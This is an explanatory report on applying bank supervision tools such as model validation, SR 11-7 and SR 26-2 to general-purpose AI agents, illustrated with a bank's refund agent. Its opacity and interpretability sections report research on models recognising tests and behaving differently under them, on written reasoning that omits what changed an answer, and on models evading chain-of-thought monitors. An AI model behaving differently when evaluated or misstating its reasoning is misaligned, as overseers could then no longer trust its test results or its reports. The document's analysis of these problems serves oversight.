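# Applying bank supervision tools to general-purpose AI agents

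## What bank supervisors do and what would be different about AI agents

Prudential supervision is the continuing official oversight of whether a financial firm operates safely. Regulation, in the narrow sense, is the set of written rules the firm must obey. In the United States, three federal agencies supervise banks: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which is responsible for national banks. Their examiners read a bank's internal documents, question its staff and press it to change its practices, including those that no rule forbids.

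A general-purpose AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out many kinds of multi-step tasks with limited human direction. Banks have begun to use such agents, and a few companies train the underlying models. Some writers on AI policy have looked to bank supervision for ideas. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, treats finance as a more illuminating comparison than nuclear power, although nuclear accidents more obviously resemble an AI catastrophe. But supervisors built their tools for banks, and each tool relies on facts about banks that may not hold for agents.

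### Why banks have supervisors as well as rules

Depositors can withdraw their money from a bank on any day, but the bank has lent most of it to people who will repay over years. A bank that could eventually pay everyone can therefore still fail if everyone withdraws at once. Because those who withdraw early get their money, the expectation of a run can be enough to start one. The United States introduced deposit insurance in the 1930s to address this problem. Insurance reassures depositors, but it also removes their reason to care what the bank does with their money. Economists call this moral hazard: people take or tolerate more risk when somebody else will bear the loss. The belief that the government will always rescue a very large bank has the same effect on those who lend to it.

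A bank's failure also harms others. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, the Harvard law professor Daniel Tarullo describes several ways this happens. The failed bank leaves debts to other firms unpaid. Depositors lose confidence in similar banks. The bank's hurried asset sales lower the value of the same assets held by others. If enough banks weaken together, creditworthy households and businesses cannot borrow, and a recession deepens. Shareholders bear little of this cost, so they don't take it into account. The public bears much of it. In 2008 and 2009, the US Treasury put more than $200 billion of capital into hundreds of banks.

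Tarullo's explanation of why banks have examiners as well as special rules starts with the difficulty of measuring risk. An environmental agency can measure a factory's emissions and compare them with a limit, but nobody can measure a bank's chance of failing that way. A rule capping that chance at, say, 1% would therefore be unenforceable. Regulators instead set requirements for observable things that should move with the risk, above all capital, the funding from owners that absorbs losses. They compare a bank's capital with its assets, weighting each asset by its riskiness.

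Such a surrogate can become a poor measure of the risk it stands for. Under the first international capital rules, banks had to hold capital against a promise to lend to a customer only if the promise ran for more than a year. Banks then wrote many promises for just under a year. Regulators had presumably set the zero charge expecting a mixture of short and long promises, so the banks fully complied with the rule while carrying more risk than the regulators had allowed for.

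Two features of banking make this drift hard to catch from outside. First, a published balance sheet shows how much a bank has lent against commercial property but not how carefully it chose the borrowers, and the borrower on a bad loan may pay on time for years until the economy turns. Second, a bank's raw material is money, which managers can move into a new line of business much faster than a manufacturer can retool a plant.

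*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by Peter Wills, reduces supervision to two elements, the power to gather information and the discretion to act on it. Bank examiners can read internal risk assessments, interview employees at every level, look at new products before they reach the market and demand changes when they find something worrying. Most of what they tell a bank is not legally binding, but it carries weight because of the sanctions behind it, which took a century to develop. After 1863 the OCC could do little to a reckless national bank except close it, and then only if the bank had also broken the statute. Congress added orders to stop unsafe practices in 1966 and money penalties in 1978. Examiners also rate each bank, usually once a year, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. A poor rating raises what the bank pays for deposit insurance and requires it to seek approval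 before changing its directors or senior managers.

Experts disagree about how far this discretion should reach. Neither Congress nor the agencies have specified how safe supervision should make a bank. Tarullo argues that the rules already reflect a choice about how much risk of failure society will accept in return for lending. He thinks supervisors should stop banks from undermining that choice, but should not quietly make the requirements stricter themselves. Wills also lists drawbacks of discretion: arbitrary decisions, deference to an industry that pays far better than the government, and firms left unsure how to comply. In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he proposes reserving supervision for problems that no other kind of regulation can solve.

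Access also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it well. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which failed in March 2023, had quadrupled in size in a few years and put much of the money into long-dated bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The rules allowed a bank of its size to leave those losses out of its capital as long as it did not sell the bonds. At the end of 2022 it reported $15 billion of equity, but at market prices its equity was about minus $3 billion. Examiners had the access to see this, yet the records that the Federal Reserve later released contain no sign that they grasped how severe the danger was. When SVB's own risk models produced bad results, management changed the models' assumptions, and the examiners took no quick or tough action. Tarullo makes the fair point that the public sees supervisors' work mainly when a bank fails, and that studies of wider samples,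 taken together, suggest supervision has made banks safer.

### The tools

Bank supervisors have several specific tools beyond a general right to look and object. In model validation, people independent of a model's builders check that it is sound and fit for its intended use. US guidance on model validation dates from 2011 (SR 11-7). Its April 2026 replacement (SR 26-2) excludes generative and agentic AI, as the OCC announced at the time. In an examination, the supervisor's employees inspect a firm using legal access to its non-public information. A capital buffer is funding from owners, above a required minimum, that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors suffer any. A stress test estimates how a firm would fare in a severe scenario, and the supervisor attaches consequences to the result. A living will, formally a resolution plan, sets out how a bank could wind down without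 a public rescue or wide disruption. Systemic designation is an official finding that a firm's failure would damage the wider system, and it brings stricter oversight. Some supervisors can also look at outside suppliers on which many banks depend.

### An agent and its parts

Suppose a bank uses an AI agent in customer service. The agent answers customers, moves money between accounts and writes the small programs that produce statements and reports. A customer complains that the bank took the same payment twice. The agent looks up the account, finds the duplicate, returns the money, traces the fault to a script and fixes it. Without the agent, a call-centre employee, a payments clerk and a programmer would each have done part of the job, under separate managers and with separate limits on what they could access or change.

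The agent has five parts. The model is a trained neural network that takes in text and produces text, including the choice of what to do next. The bank writes the instructions, which describe the job. The tools are programs that the model can use, here the account database, the payment system and a code editor. Permissions limit what the model may do with those tools. For instance, it may refund up to $500 without a person's approval. Memory carries information from one step or conversation to the next.

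*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded such features for 30 widely used agents. To count as an agent, a product had to work with little oversight, pursue a broad objective through at least three tool operations without step-by-step instructions, change things in its environment as well as talk, and handle vague requests. The bank's agent would meet all four criteria.

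Changing any one part of an agent can change the risk. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, point out that the same model can make a very different agent depending on its tools and surroundings, and they ask when a modified agent becomes a different one. If the bank raises the refund limit from $500 to $50,000, the largest possible mistake grows a hundredfold even though the model is the same. The supplier could also replace the model without changing any permissions, and the bank's test results would then describe a system it no longer uses.

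### The bank that uses the agent and the company that builds the model

The bank in the example is a deployer, a firm that uses an agent in its own business. The company that trained the model is the developer. One company can be both, but banks seldom train leading models themselves. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied used models from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A third company may sell the bank a ready-made kit for building agents on a developer's model.

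Supervisors already have powers over a bank that deploys an AI agent, including the right to enter the bank. Examiners need to determine whether the bank controls what its agent does with customers and their money. The framework the OCC issued to its examiners in November 2026 covers this case and lists payments, credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service among the uses.

Wills argues for supervising the developer, which would mean overseeing a company that takes no deposits and whose model is used inside many firms at once, most of them outside finance. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain that the law can attach duties to particular uses of AI, to particular models or to the company that develops them. They favour the company, and cite finance and insurance as fields where US law already does this because risky products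 change quickly.

A single mishap can raise different questions for the bank's examiner and for an official supervising the developer. If the agent sends refunds to the wrong people, the examiner will want to know why the limit was so high and who was watching. The official would want to know whether every other copy of the model has the same fault. The remedies also differ. The bank can lower the limit, but the developer would have to retrain the model, and the developer should not be looking through the bank's ledgers.

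### Generality, and what it is not

Generality is the ability of one system to do many tasks, including some that nobody specified or tested. People often confuse it with autonomy, the ability to act without outside direction, and with capability, how well a system performs a given task. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score autonomy and generality separately, each from 0 to 5. The four systems they scored are now old, but the scores still show that a system's autonomy and generality can differ.

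| System | What it does | Autonomy | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | Converses, drafts and translates text | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Does all that and operates a computer | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo | Drives a car | 4 | 2 |

The Waymo car is the most autonomous of the four, but it only drives. ChatGPT-3.5 could do far more kinds of task, but it needed a person to start each one and check the result. AlphaGo played Go at a superhuman level and could do nothing else, so its capability was very high and its generality was about as low as a working system's can be. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote a definition from earlier work by Morris and colleagues, in which generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard of performance. Capability determines how high that standard could be on any one task.

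None of the three is the same as danger. The OCC tells examiners that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could carry more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. The difference in risk comes from the permissions. Generality adds a separate problem, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe as unexpected behaviour when people use a system in contexts that nobody anticipated. For example, a customer might ask the bank's agent to sort five years of transactions by tax treatment, a request nobody at the bank planned for. The agent can read the account and write code, so it may well write a program to sort them and, in doing so, give something close to tax advice.

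A bank can limit what an agent can do by taking away its code editor or confining it to a fixed menu of refunds. The underlying model is as general as before, but the agent can do less with it. These limits also make the agent less useful to the bank, since much of its appeal is that it can handle requests no one wrote a procedure for.

### Three kinds of opacity

Opacity is the difficulty of knowing why a system acts as it does. For AI agents it has three sources, and naming them separately helps because a supervisor would need different tools for each.

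The familiar kind of opacity is withheld information. Staufer and colleagues found no public answers to 135 of the 240 safety-related items they checked across their 30 agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores how much developers disclose each year, reports that the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. In all these cases, someone inside a company may well have the answer. A bank's loan book is opaque in the same sense, and the standard response is to give supervisors a legal right to see the files.

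No file contains the explanation for an AI agent's unexplained behaviour. Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, observes that regulators always know less than the firms they oversee, but that with AI even the insiders are still learning what their systems can do. Suppose a bank's agent refunds one customer and refuses another whose complaint looks identical. The developer's engineers can inspect every number inside the model and still not find a reason that a person could check. They can have the model produce an explanation, but that is more output from the same model and may not describe what led to the refusal. An examiner with unlimited legal access would have the same problem.

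The remaining source is test-dependent behaviour. Models can often tell from cues in their input that they are being evaluated. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of this ability, notes that it can distort results in either direction, since a model may behave well because it is being tested or badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which cites an Anthropic document, an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was in a test.

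Evidence that a model recognises a test does not show that it behaves differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which ran eight experiments on 37 openly available models, treats these as separate questions and concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of awareness they measured. Uncertainty about whether recognition changed the behaviour is enough to cause a supervisor problems, since a clean result could come from a safe agent or from one that recognised the test. Banks adapt to measurement too, as the loan promises of just under a year show, but people at the bank made that decision, and an examiner could find the memo or question the person who wrote it. A model's behaviour can change under test without anyone at the developer or the bank intending it or noticing.

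### What a supervisory tool depends on

Bank supervision tools depend on conditions that banks usually meet, so supervisors seldom state them. Five of these conditions matter most when the tools are applied to AI agents: a defined use to judge the agent against, evidence an outsider can check, a quantity that tracks the risk, time to act, and a remedy that still works after failure. Each tool depends on some of these more than others. Model validation mainly needs a defined use and checkable evidence. A capital buffer is of little use without a quantity to size it by, and a living will needs both time to act and a remedy.

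Reviewers can judge whether a model is fit for its purpose only if they know what that purpose is. The purpose of a model that estimates the chance of default on a mortgage can be stated in a sentence, and a reviewer can compare its estimates with what borrowers later did. The OCC's framework starts with the same requirement for agents, that the bank should define the actions an agent may take. The bank can feasibly define its agent's refund limits and account access, but it is much harder to define what the agent may do in response to everything a customer might type. The developer's task is harder still because it sells one model for an open-ended range of uses and cannot list them.

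Evidence has to be checkable by someone who did not produce it. An examiner who doubts a loan can pull the file, read the property valuation and order another if necessary. Some of an agent's work can be checked in the same way. For example, the payment system records the amount, time and recipient of every refund, and the model's statements about itself cannot change that record. Claims about how the agent would act in situations that have not yet arisen are harder to check, because its behaviour can be unexplained and can differ when it is being tested.

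Much can depend on a single number in capital rules, and that number can stop tracking risk. SVB's reported capital ratios stood well above the required minimums while its bonds lost value. AI policy has had the same problem. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan recount that OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many of the largest ones in mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below that threshold. Part of its strength came from computation used while answering, which a training threshold does not count. Deployers may find a workable number more easily. A bank, for example, knows how much money its agent can move in an hour without approval, though that figure does not measure the risk of bad advice or faulty code.

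Supervisors also need time to act between the first sign of trouble and the harm. SVB announced on 8 March 2023 that it had sold $24 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion. On 9 March depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and that evening the bank expected another $100 billion to leave the next day. Regulators closed it on 10 March, two days after the announcement. They had had most of a year since the first sharp rises in interest rates, but they acted slowly. With an AI agent, the time between visible trouble and harm can be much shorter than two days, because the agent can repeat a mistaken transfer thousands of times before anyone reads a report. Whether a slower stage comes first, with warning signs that a person could read, depends on the kind of failure.

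Authorities can still limit the damage after a bank fails. In March 2023 they guaranteed uninsured deposits and lent to other banks on generous terms, and the crisis was short. Such remedies work because the harm is mostly financial, and someone can replace lost money. An AI agent can also cause harm of this kind, for example by issuing a mistaken refund. But if a bank's agent sends customers' records to a stranger, the bank can pay compensation but cannot undo the disclosure. Similarly, a developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

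### Copying what a tool does or how it looks

Someone applying a bank supervision tool to AI agents can copy its form or its function. The form of a capital requirement is a ratio of owners' funding to risk-weighted assets. Its function is to make owners bear losses first, which gives them a reason to be careful. A government could copy the form by requiring an AI developer to keep owners' funding at some percentage of its assets. But that percentage might have no connection to the harm the developer's models could do, because the assets are largely computers and the harm would fall on other people. To copy the function, the government would first work out what losses the developer could cause and who would suffer them, then look for something that could absorb those losses, which might not resemble bank capital. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes buffers and stress tests for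 frontier AI, modelled on the post-2008 financial reforms, and likewise makes borrowing these tools conditional on "explicit translation".

Even within banking, a supervisory tool can keep its form without serving its function. Model validation takes the form of a report by a separate team, but its function is to have the model reviewed by someone who understands it, gains nothing by approving it, and can have it changed or stopped. The bank in the example could commission a complete report on its agent from a team that meets none of these conditions. Examiners can make the same mistake. On Tarullo's reading of the released documents, examiners at SVB looked almost exclusively at the bank's process for managing the risk of running short of cash, while its actual cash position grew steadily worse.

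## Model validation: checking that a model is fit for its use

Banks validate models because they use formulas to make decisions about very many customers, and an error in a formula is repeated for every one of them. The US Federal Reserve and OCC set out the method in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7. It describes validators' work more fully than its much shorter replacement, SR 26-2.

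The Federal Reserve and OCC traced model risk to two causes. A model can contain errors in its theory, data or code. People can also use a sound model for something it doesn't suit, as when a bank builds a model on salaried borrowers and then applies it to the self-employed. This kind of misuse is a particular worry with a system as general as the agent.

### What counts as a model

Under SR 11-7, a model was a quantitative method that applied statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could include an expert's judgement, but the output had to be quantitative. A formula that estimates a borrower's chance of default clearly fits this definition.

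The bank's customer-service agent doesn't fit the guidance's definition of a model well. Its language model computes a probability for every possible next word, but the bank uses the agent's refunds and replies, which are not estimates. So even before 2026, a bank could have argued that its agent fell outside the guidance. The Federal Reserve and OCC had added in a footnote that more qualitative approaches, though outside the definition, should also go through a rigorous control process, but they did not describe that process.

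### A credit scorecard

Suppose a bank builds a scorecard for personal loans to salaried customers. An applicant gains or loses points for time in the current job, missed payments over the past two years, the share of card limits in use and a few other facts. The total corresponds to a chance of default within a year, so a score of 620, for example, means 2%. The bank's analysts set the points using the records of past borrowers, and a separate team must now decide whether the bank may use the scorecard.

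The team starts with conceptual soundness, meaning the quality of the design. It reads the analysts' reasons for choosing these facts and leaving out others, compares the approach with published research and with alternatives, and checks whether the past borrowers resemble future applicants. It also runs a sensitivity analysis, changing an input slightly and watching the output. If an applicant whose card use rises from 49% to 51% loses half the available points, something is wrong with the scorecard. The team tries extreme inputs too, such as an applicant with no credit history, to find where the scorecard stops working.

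Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what later happened. Back-testing, its best-known form, does this for a period that the analysts did not use to build the model. If 10,000 borrowers each had a predicted 2% chance of default, the bank should expect about 200 defaults. If borrowers default independently, chance alone would keep the count between roughly 173 and 227 in 19 years out of 20. If the count were 290, the analysts might have missed a variable, or a recession might have hit many borrowers together, so that their defaults were not independent. The team separately checks how well the model ranks borrowers by risk, since a model can rank them correctly and still understate everyone's risk by half.

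These results take a year to arrive, so the Federal Reserve and OCC also wanted early-warning measures that start soon after launch. Missed first payments would be one such measure here. Even a perfect back-test is incomplete, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Once the scorecard is in use, ongoing monitoring checks that the incoming data are still accurate, that nobody has altered the code without approval, and that the customers have not changed. The team compares scores with those from a credit bureau, a step called benchmarking. It also studies overrides, cases in which a loan officer ignored the score. If officers often override the scorecard, or if their decisions in those cases consistently turn out better than its answers, it probably needs rebuilding. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year.

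All this work depends on what the guidance called effective challenge, which is criticism from people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. The Federal Reserve and OCC named three conditions for it. The critics need a reason to be honest, which usually means that they neither built the model nor gain from its approval. They also need the technical skill to understand the model, and enough influence inside the bank for someone to act on what they find. The guidance's practical test of influence was a record of cases in which the bank changed a model, or its use of one, after validation. Loan officers make poor substitutes for these critics because they seldom report errors that benefit them.

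The bank also keeps a model inventory, a list of every model in use, in development or recently retired. Each entry gives the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, its inputs, the people responsible and the dates of past and planned validations. With a complete list, the bank can see, for example, that six of its models rely on the same bureau data.

If the bank buys the scorecard from a vendor, the vendor may refuse to reveal the code. Under SR 11-7 the bank still had to validate its own use of the product. It was expected to get evidence from the vendor about the product's design, test results and known limits, and to rely more on sensitivity analysis, benchmarking and its own customers' outcomes. The Federal Reserve and OCC also wanted the bank to keep as much knowledge in-house as it could, in case the vendor went out of business.

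### The same steps on the agent

A validator first needs to know what the bank's agent is for. The bank can state only part of this purpose, such as what counts as a duplicate payment, because it cannot list the questions that customers will ask.

To assess conceptual soundness, the validator can review the instructions, tools and permissions that the bank wrote or chose. There is much less to review in the model itself, because no analyst chose its variables, the bank usually cannot see its training data, and published research on how such models work in general does not show why this one would refuse a particular refund.

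Sensitivity analysis carries over to agents more easily. The validator can submit the same complaint twice, changing only the customer's name or the order of the sentences, and see whether the decision changes. The agent may answer the same input differently on different runs, so the validator has to repeat each comparison. Covering the possible inputs is a bigger difficulty. A scorecard has perhaps ten inputs, and a tester can vary each one across its full range, but a typed complaint has no such range, and it isn't obvious what an extreme one would be.

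Outcomes analysis depends on predictions that events can confirm or refute, but the agent mostly makes decisions. When it refunds a duplicate payment, the ledger shows whether the payment was a duplicate, so the bank can check the decision as well as it checks the scorecard, and much faster. If the agent missorts a customer's transactions for tax, the customer may discover the mistake a year later or never, and may not tell the bank. A script it repairs may not fail until the end of the quarter. When a reply is merely unhelpful or slightly misleading, the only outcome to check is another person's opinion of it.

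Monitoring overrides also works well for AI agents. Each time an employee reverses a refund, the bank gets a record of the disagreement that it can study. Changes to the model are harder to manage. SR 11-7 called for banks to validate material changes before using them. A bank that owns its scorecard decides when to change it, but a developer that hosts a model may update it on its own schedule. The bank would need a contract that fixes the model version and requires the developer to give notice of a replacement.

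Agents can make it hard to keep a model inventory complete. SR 11-7 treated any variation that needed its own validation as a separate entry, so the same agent with a new tool might need a new entry. Agents also write small programs, and a program that estimates a customer's future balance is arguably a model too. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that spreadsheets and similar tools that employees build for themselves are especially prone to model risk. An agent could produce such tools much faster than anyone could list them.

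Effective challenge weakens because the bank and the developer each have only part of the competence and influence it requires. The bank's validators know payments and can get the refund limit lowered or the project cancelled, but they can't have the model retrained. The developer's engineers can retrain it, but they work for the company selling it. The vendor rules in SR 11-7 would call for the developer to provide its design evidence, test results and known limits. A developer can provide some of this, but it wrote its tests for a product with thousands of possible uses rather than for the bank's refunds.

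### How many tests would be enough

If nobody can fully review the design, the bank could test the agent so many times that the design hardly matters. Suppose it wants to show, with 95% confidence, that the agent fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance that *n* independent trials would all succeed is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. The bank needs enough trials for that chance to fall to 5%, so that an agent this bad would be unlikely to produce a clean run:

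0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

About 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to support the claim that an agent fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests. If one trial fails, the bank needs more than 4,700 in total. For a limit of 1 in a million, it would need about 3 million trials without a failure. An agent that fails on just under 1 in 1,000 requests and handles 10,000 a day will still fail nearly ten times a day.

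Running 3,000 trials is feasible, at least where answers can be checked against the ledger. But a general-purpose agent is harder to validate because the result holds only for the mix of tasks in the sample. Suppose that 30 of the 3,000 trials (1%) were questions about tax. If the agent passed all 30, the bank would know only that the failure rate on tax questions is below about 9.5%, because an agent with that failure rate would pass all 30 about 5% of the time (0.905 to the power of 30). If users then heard that the agent was good at tax, and tax questions grew to a fifth of the total, the tests would be compatible with a 9.5% failure rate on that fifth. That alone would give an overall failure rate of 1.9%, 19 times the limit that the bank thought it had established. The 3,000 trials set no limit on the failure rate for kinds of task that were not in the sample.

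The trials must also be independent. A tester who writes 30 complaints and rewords each one 100 times has 3,000 trials, but they may give little more information than the original 30. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does at work, which is uncertain for models that recognise tests. Trials of one version of the model are weak evidence about the next, so the bank may have to start again when the model is updated.

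Long tasks make the target harder to reach. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and errors are independent, it has about a 40% chance of making at least one error in 50 steps (1 − 0.99^50). Reducing that chance to 1% would require an error rate of about 1 in 5,000 steps.

| Error rate per step | Chance of at least one error in 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1.0% |

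Real agents differ from this calculation in two ways. They sometimes notice and correct a mistake, so an error at one step need not make the task fail. Errors also tend to cluster, since an agent that misreads an account number at step 3 will keep using the wrong number. Clustering means that fewer tasks fail than the calculation suggests, but those that do may go badly wrong. A bank can avoid some of the guesswork by testing whole tasks instead of steps. It would take about 300 complete tasks without a failure to show a failure rate below 1%, which is still some 15,000 steps at 50 steps per task.

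### Whether anyone can explain a decision

In SR 26-2, the agencies recognised that reviewing a model's theory is not always practical. When it isn't, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* offers two substitutes: interpretability measures and benchmarking against other models. The agencies wrote this for the AI that remains within the guidance, such as a neural network that scores card payments for fraud, which leaves open whether the substitutes would also work for agents.

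An interpretability measure is a calculation that indicates what drove a model's output. For the fraud network, a common technique estimates how much each input contributed by comparing the score with and without it. An analyst may learn that the foreign location added 30 points to the score and the time of day added 5. The technique needs a fixed list of meaningful inputs, but the bank's agent reads pages of conversation and account history, then takes perhaps 50 actions, each of which changes what it reads next.

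*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, looked inside a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers replaced parts of the model with a stand-in whose components tended to correspond to recognisable ideas, then traced which components influenced which. When the model added 36 and 59, one internal path estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The paper reported satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried, and these were short prompts that experts had studied by hand. A validator could not study a few thousand refund decisions this way.

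The arithmetic example also bears on a simpler check, reading the model's own account of its reasoning. Many models now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In 2025, another group at Anthropic tested how complete this text is in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. The reasoning did so in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1, so someone reading it would usually have missed what changed the answer.

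Those models are old by now, and the test used questions that a model can answer without writing much down, so results may differ on harder tasks. In another 2025 paper, *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Google DeepMind researchers found that models had trouble hiding what they were doing when they needed the written steps to finish the task. Stated reasoning is therefore worth monitoring for signs of trouble, especially in long tasks. It is weaker as an explanation of a short decision, such as refusing a refund.

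A validator can test an agent's stated reason for a decision by changing the fact it cites. Suppose the agent refuses a refund and writes that the complaint arrived after the 60-day limit. The validator changes the date to day 30, keeps everything else the same and runs the case 20 times. If the agent still refuses, the stated reason was at best incomplete. This is a sensitivity analysis of one explanation. It shows whether a factor matters in this case, and perhaps in similar ones, but not how the agent would treat a different kind of complaint.

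A Google paper on model risk guidance for machine learning argues that regulators should rely mainly on extensive outcome testing, since explaining specific outputs may not establish that the model as a whole is sound. Google sells AI to banks and would find this standard convenient, but the point is reasonable, because even a good explanation of one loan refusal leaves the model's other decisions unexamined. However, outcome testing covers only the tasks in the sample, and the natural way to judge the model on other tasks is with a theory of how it works. The validator of a credit scorecard has both outcome tests and such a theory.

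Benchmarking has a similar limit. The bank could compare the agent's decisions with those of a second agent built on another developer's model. Disagreements would show which cases a person should examine, but agreement is weaker evidence, because two language models that learned from much of the same text may share their mistakes. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC warned banks not to take false comfort when a model matched its benchmark. Certavixx Technologies, a vendor, warns in a comment letter to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that effective challenge can disappear unnoticed if the AI that checks an agent shares its model or data.

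An AI grader that shares the agent's mistakes is worse than one that misses failures at random. Suppose a grader marks the 3,000 trials and misses one failure in five at random. If it finds no failures, the result supports a limit of 1 in 800 on the failure rate instead of 1 in 1,000, which is a small loss. But if the grader misses every failure of one kind because it makes the same error itself, the agent could fail that way any number of times and the grader would still find no failures.

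### What changed in April 2026

The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC issued SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, describes it as a move towards a more flexible approach built on principles. The main differences from SR 11-7 are these:

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A model is | a quantitative method applying statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory | a *complex* quantitative method applying statistical, economic or financial theory |
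| Outside the definition | methods whose output is not quantitative | also simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind it |
| Banks concerned | all, with effort in proportion to size and model use | mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Review | at least once a year | as often as the model's purpose, method and changes warrant |
| Generative and agentic AI | no mention | out of scope |

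Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) points out that the definition is narrower, since a model must now be complex and "mathematical" theories no longer count. The credit scorecard probably still qualifies because statistical theory determined how many points each fact earns, even though adding them up is simple arithmetic. On the same day, the OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models and its handbook on model risk.

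A bank below the $30 billion threshold may still fall under the guidance if it depends heavily on complex models or has activities outside ordinary community banking. The agencies largely kept the method. The Federal Reserve text retains conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis, monitoring, vendor validation and effective challenge, which still requires expertise, independence and standing. It describes keeping a model inventory as common industry practice, whereas SR 11-7 told banks to maintain one.

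According to the introduction, a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with the guidance, and this may have larger consequences. SR 11-7 was also guidance, but it described its contents as supervisory expectations, and examiners could press banks to meet them. Under a footnote in the new guidance, however, the agencies may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The consulting firm CRA (2026) concludes that managers have more discretion but must be able to defend how they use it, for example by explaining which methods count as models and why some get lighter checks.

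Footnote 3 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The next sentence leaves the bank responsible for determining, through its own risk management, suitable controls for any system the guidance omits. A large bank can draw on 15 years of detailed practice when it validates a scorecard, but it has only that one sentence for an agent that can move customers' money. The Federal Reserve and OCC left a similar gap in 2011 with their footnote on qualitative approaches, but few banks then had anything important that fell into it.

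The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, said the agencies would issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including agents. They do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026. In November they extended the comment period on a separate proposal about outside suppliers, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the OCC's November framework for examiners treats some model risk principles as possibly instructive for agents.

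### Countries that keep AI in scope

In the UK, by contrast, bank supervisors use a definition of a model that can include a system that writes text. The definition is in supervisory statement SS1/23, which the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, put into effect in May 2024. It closely follows SR 11-7's definition but also allows the output to be qualitative. The statement applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements.

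Canada's supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of its Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline covers insurers as well as banks and names AI and machine learning in its definition of a model. The Monetary Authority of Singapore took a third approach in November 2025, when it proposed separate guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. The proposal explicitly covers generative AI and agents. An institution would keep an inventory of its AI uses and rate each one by its possible impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it.

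Banks' daily practice can fall well short of the formal scope of model risk management. McKinsey's *Evolving model risk management in the age of AI* reports a survey in which fewer than 30% of European banks had included generative and agentic AI in their model risk management frameworks. A UK validator who does validate an agent also needs the 3,000 trials and has the same trouble explaining a refusal. SS1/23 strengthens the validator's position, because the bank must make someone responsible for the agent and a validator who objects can cite a supervisor's expectation.

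### Why the US agencies left agents out

One reading of the exclusion is that the method does not fit agents. GARP (2026), a professional association for risk managers, argues that SR 11-7 assumed, without saying so, that a model has a bounded scope and stable parameters, and that someone can reconstruct afterwards how it reached a decision. An agent can violate all three assumptions, whereas a scorecard meets them. On this view, the agencies were right to stop banks from stretching the method to cover agents, though they offered no alternative. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must now sort out the problems of agents themselves.

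The other reading is that the technology changes too fast for fixed guidance. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* defends the footnote on these grounds and expects more guidance to follow, with banks' other obligations applying in the meantime. In a speech that the ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported in May, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, also called for adaptable guidance because AI is evolving so quickly. She thought the agencies should assess whether the existing guidance is fit for the future.

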